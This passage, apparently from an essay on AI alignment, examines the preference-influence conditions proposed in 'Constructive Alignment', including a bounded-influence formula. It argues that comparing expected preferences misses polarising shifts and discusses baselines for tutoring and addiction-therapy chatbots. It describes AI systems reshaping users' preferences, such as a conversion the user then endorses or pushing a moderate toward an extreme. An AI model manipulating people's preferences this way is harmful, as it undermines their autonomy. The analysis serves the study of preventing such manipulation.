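Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward. Bob the believer endorses his conversion, so the other conditions have to rule it out. Bounded influence can do this if the limits are tight enough. In symbols, it requires

$$\sum_{t}\Delta_t\le B\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta_t\le\delta_{\max},\qquad \Delta_t=d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right),$$

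where $d$ measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ and under the baseline $\pi_0$. The limit $B$ applies to the total shift and $\delta_{\max}$ to the shift at any one time.

Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes in opposite directions. If a political moderate has a score of 0, and polarising posts are equally likely to move them to −1 or to 1, their expected score is still 0. The measured influence is therefore zero, even though the person is certain to end up at an extreme. Comparing whole probability distributions, as the constrained real-time objective does, would detect this change.

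*Constructive Alignment* offers the conditions as a starting point and reports no experiments with them. It leaves open how to measure preferences, how tight the limits should be and which baseline to use. When the AI is a teacher, the baseline can be a human tutor's influence, since a pupil whom nobody influences learns very little. For someone with an addiction, a baseline without intervention would be wrong, because the drug would keep shaping their preferences. A therapy chatbot that had to stay close to that baseline could do little to help them recover, so its designers would have to decide for themselves that recovery is a change for the better.
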